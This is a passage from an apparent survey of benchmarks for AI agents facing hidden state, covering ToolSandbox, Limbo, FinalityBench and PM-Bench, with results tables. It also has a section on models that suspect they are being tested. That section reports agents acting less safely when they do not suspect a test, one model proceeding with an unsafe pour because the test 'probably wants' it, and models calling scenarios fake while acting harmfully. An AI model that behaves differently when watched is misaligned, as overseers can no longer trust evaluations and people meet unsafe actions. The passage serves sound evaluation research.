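*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), from Apple, is an early test of tools with hidden dependencies. It contains 1,032 scenarios for a simulated phone assistant. For example, a user asks the assistant to send a text message without mentioning that cellular service is off. The assistant has to turn the service on first, which fails if the phone is in low battery mode. The scoring uses "milestones", events that must happen, and "minefields", events that must not. If a minefield event occurs, the whole scenario scores zero.

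GPT-4o had the highest overall score, 73.0 out of 100. On the scenarios with state dependencies, it scored 84.0. The older GPT-4 scored 69.2 on these, below the smaller GPT-3.5 at 82.6. GPT-4 tended to issue dependent commands at the same time, so it might try to send the message before the service was on.

These scores are two years old, and the dependencies were fairly forgiving. Sending a message without service produces an error, so the assistant can tell that something is wrong, whereas deleting the live table produces none. Later tests include more of these silent failures.

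| Test | What the agent can't see at first | Leading model's result |
|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox (Lu and colleagues), 2024 | phone settings | GPT-4o: 73.0 out of 100 |
| AgentAbstain (Liu, Zhang and colleagues), July 2026 | a reason not to act, in some of the pairs | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 59.5% of pairs |
| BreakingWeb (Yin and colleagues), September 2026 | a fault in the website | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 44.5%, against 72.1% without the fault |
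| Limbo (Li), September 2026 | whether a failed or timed-out request took effect | GPT-6 Astra: 79% with every action done exactly once |
| FinalityBench (Sharma), September 2026 | whether a payment will go through | Gemini 3.6 Flash: 93.0% of 86 runs |

The percentages measure different things, so they don't show that one kind of hidden state is harder than another. Only Limbo tested both GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. AgentAbstain and BreakingWeb included neither, and newer models may do better than the ones they tested.

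An agent can also check too often. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) uses PM-Bench, which gives an agent a simulated week of errands. Some errands show up as due only if the agent checks a separate source of information. In two runs, a small Qwen model queried such a source several hundred times in a single step. A pass-or-fail score doesn't measure this, so a test should also count the checks and the resources they use.

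### When the agent suspects a test

All these results could be too favorable if agents behave more carefully when they think someone is testing them. In *SayDo* (2026), AI models controlled a simulated robot and faced hazardous requests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the most obviously dangerous requests may also look most like tests. In one episode, a model guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done" and went ahead with an unsafe pour.

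Other evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that in openly available models, the ability to detect a test is only weakly related to changing behavior because of it. But according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often.

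Suspecting that it is being tested can also make an agent more reckless, as in Anthropic's replication tests, where models called the situation fake while taking harmful actions. So a tester can't correct for suspicion by always adjusting the results in the same direction.

Matched pairs help a little. If both cases look equally artificial, an agent that deletes the test table and spares the live one must have used the difference between them. This shows that the agent can tell them apart, but not how often it will do so in ordinary work. If agent B's error rate rose from 2% to 20% outside the test, its expected loss at L = 1,000 would rise from 3.3 to 6.9.

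Letting the agent work on real requests while the surrounding software holds back each deletion and records it for a person to review can make a test harder to recognize. The first deletion in each session is the most informative, because afterward the agent may notice that the table it tried to delete is still there and become suspicious.
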